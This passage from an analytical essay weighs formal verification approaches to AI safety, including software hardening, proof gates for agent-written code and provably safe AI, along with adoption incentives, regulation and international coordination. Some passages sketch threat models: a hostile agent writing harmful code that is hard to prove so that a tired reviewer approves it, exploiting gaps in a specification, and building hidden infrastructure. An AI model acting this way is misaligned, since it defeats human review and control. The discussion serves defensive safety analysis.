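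| Someone pays or insists | Partly. AI companies and governments pay, but many users can wait for others to do so. | Mostly. The company that runs the agents also saves on review. | Poorly. Cautious developers bear the cost, and everyone benefits. |
| Usable specification | Mostly. Nearly every program should avoid crashes and memory errors. | Partly. Some tasks can share one, but new features need their own. | Poorly, except for narrow machines. Nobody can list every kind of harm. |
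| Justified trust | Mostly. Outsiders can recheck the proof, if it covers the version they use. | Partly. The proof is reliable, but a hostile AI may exploit gaps in the specification. | Poorly. A proof checker can't test the world model. |

Hardening does best, mainly because it can rely on generic properties. Its weak point is funding, though investors have started to back companies that could do the work. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that the London startup Sequent raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that looks for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. This is less than ARIA offers a single cybersecurity team.

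The usefulness of the proof gate depends heavily on what happens when a proof fails. Suppose agents write 100 correct changes a day and can prove 95 of them. A company could have people review the other five and still save 95% of the review work. This works well if the agents merely make mistakes. But a hostile agent can deliberately write harmful code that is hard to prove, and a tired reviewer might approve it. Protection from hostile AI matters most for safety, but it would require the company to reject all five changes, which discards correct work, or review them with great care, which takes more time.

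Trust can also be a problem when proofs pass between organizations. Ammann notes that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system they are using, and that some companies will want to provide evidence of this without revealing secrets. The recipient must also be willing to act on the proof, for example by accepting it in place of other safety evidence.

### Plans for a few companies and plans for everyone

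The history of static analysis is mostly about whether developers chose to use a tool, but companies can also require one, as Tencent does with its analyzer and Google does with its compiler checks.

An AI company or cloud provider could require proofs for its own code in the same way. A few such decisions could protect a lot of people, since many services run on the same clouds and libraries. Adoption for hardening and for proof gates inside companies therefore depends largely on whether a small number of managers see a benefit. Amazon's managers saw one for some of the company's most sensitive code, even before AI made proofs easier to produce.

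A plan that needs everyone's cooperation is much more fragile than hardening software. Suppose 20 organizations could build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 95% chance of adopting a safety method. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 adopt it is only about 36%. With hardening, proofs for 19 of 20 equally important libraries would provide roughly 95% of the benefit, although attackers will concentrate on the remaining library.

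Proposals for guaranteed safe AI differ in how much cooperation they need. A mask factory or a water company could use a verified control system without anyone else's agreement. But one commenter pointed out to Omohundro that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called this "potentially huge" and said the long-term designs require all AI systems to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

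A law could force developers to take part. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making AGI illegal unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, and compares this with the rules for selling drugs. Such a law would go far beyond the general software laws of the EU and the United States. The drug comparison supports a weaker standard than proof, because drug regulators rely mainly on trials, which produce estimates.

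A national law wouldn't bind developers in other countries. In work from 2022 to 2025, Dalrymple assumed that governments would coordinate and that everyone with enough computing power would use a safe method. Dalrymple now considers this politically unrealistic, though still technically possible. The main reason is a Chinese project, reported by Reuters at the end of 2025, to make advanced chips without equipment from the Dutch company ASML. If China's leaders expect the project to succeed, they have less reason to agree to a slowdown. Dalrymple still thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public, since both could then continue to compete.

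Dalrymple has also become more hopeful about AI itself. The dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* describes Dalrymple's growing belief that some AI systems are already aligned enough to work with. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple also expects there to be dangerous AI systems, and wants the well-behaved ones to form a coalition against them. Members of the coalition would use ARIA's tools to prove to each other that their software and designs are reliable.

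This version doesn't need every developer to cooperate, but it needs enough AI systems to be trustworthy. Proofs first appealed to Dalrymple because they would work even with AI systems that nobody could trust. Ammann lists a similar uncertainty among ARIA's open questions, since how much AI can contribute to verification still depends on its reliability and alignment.
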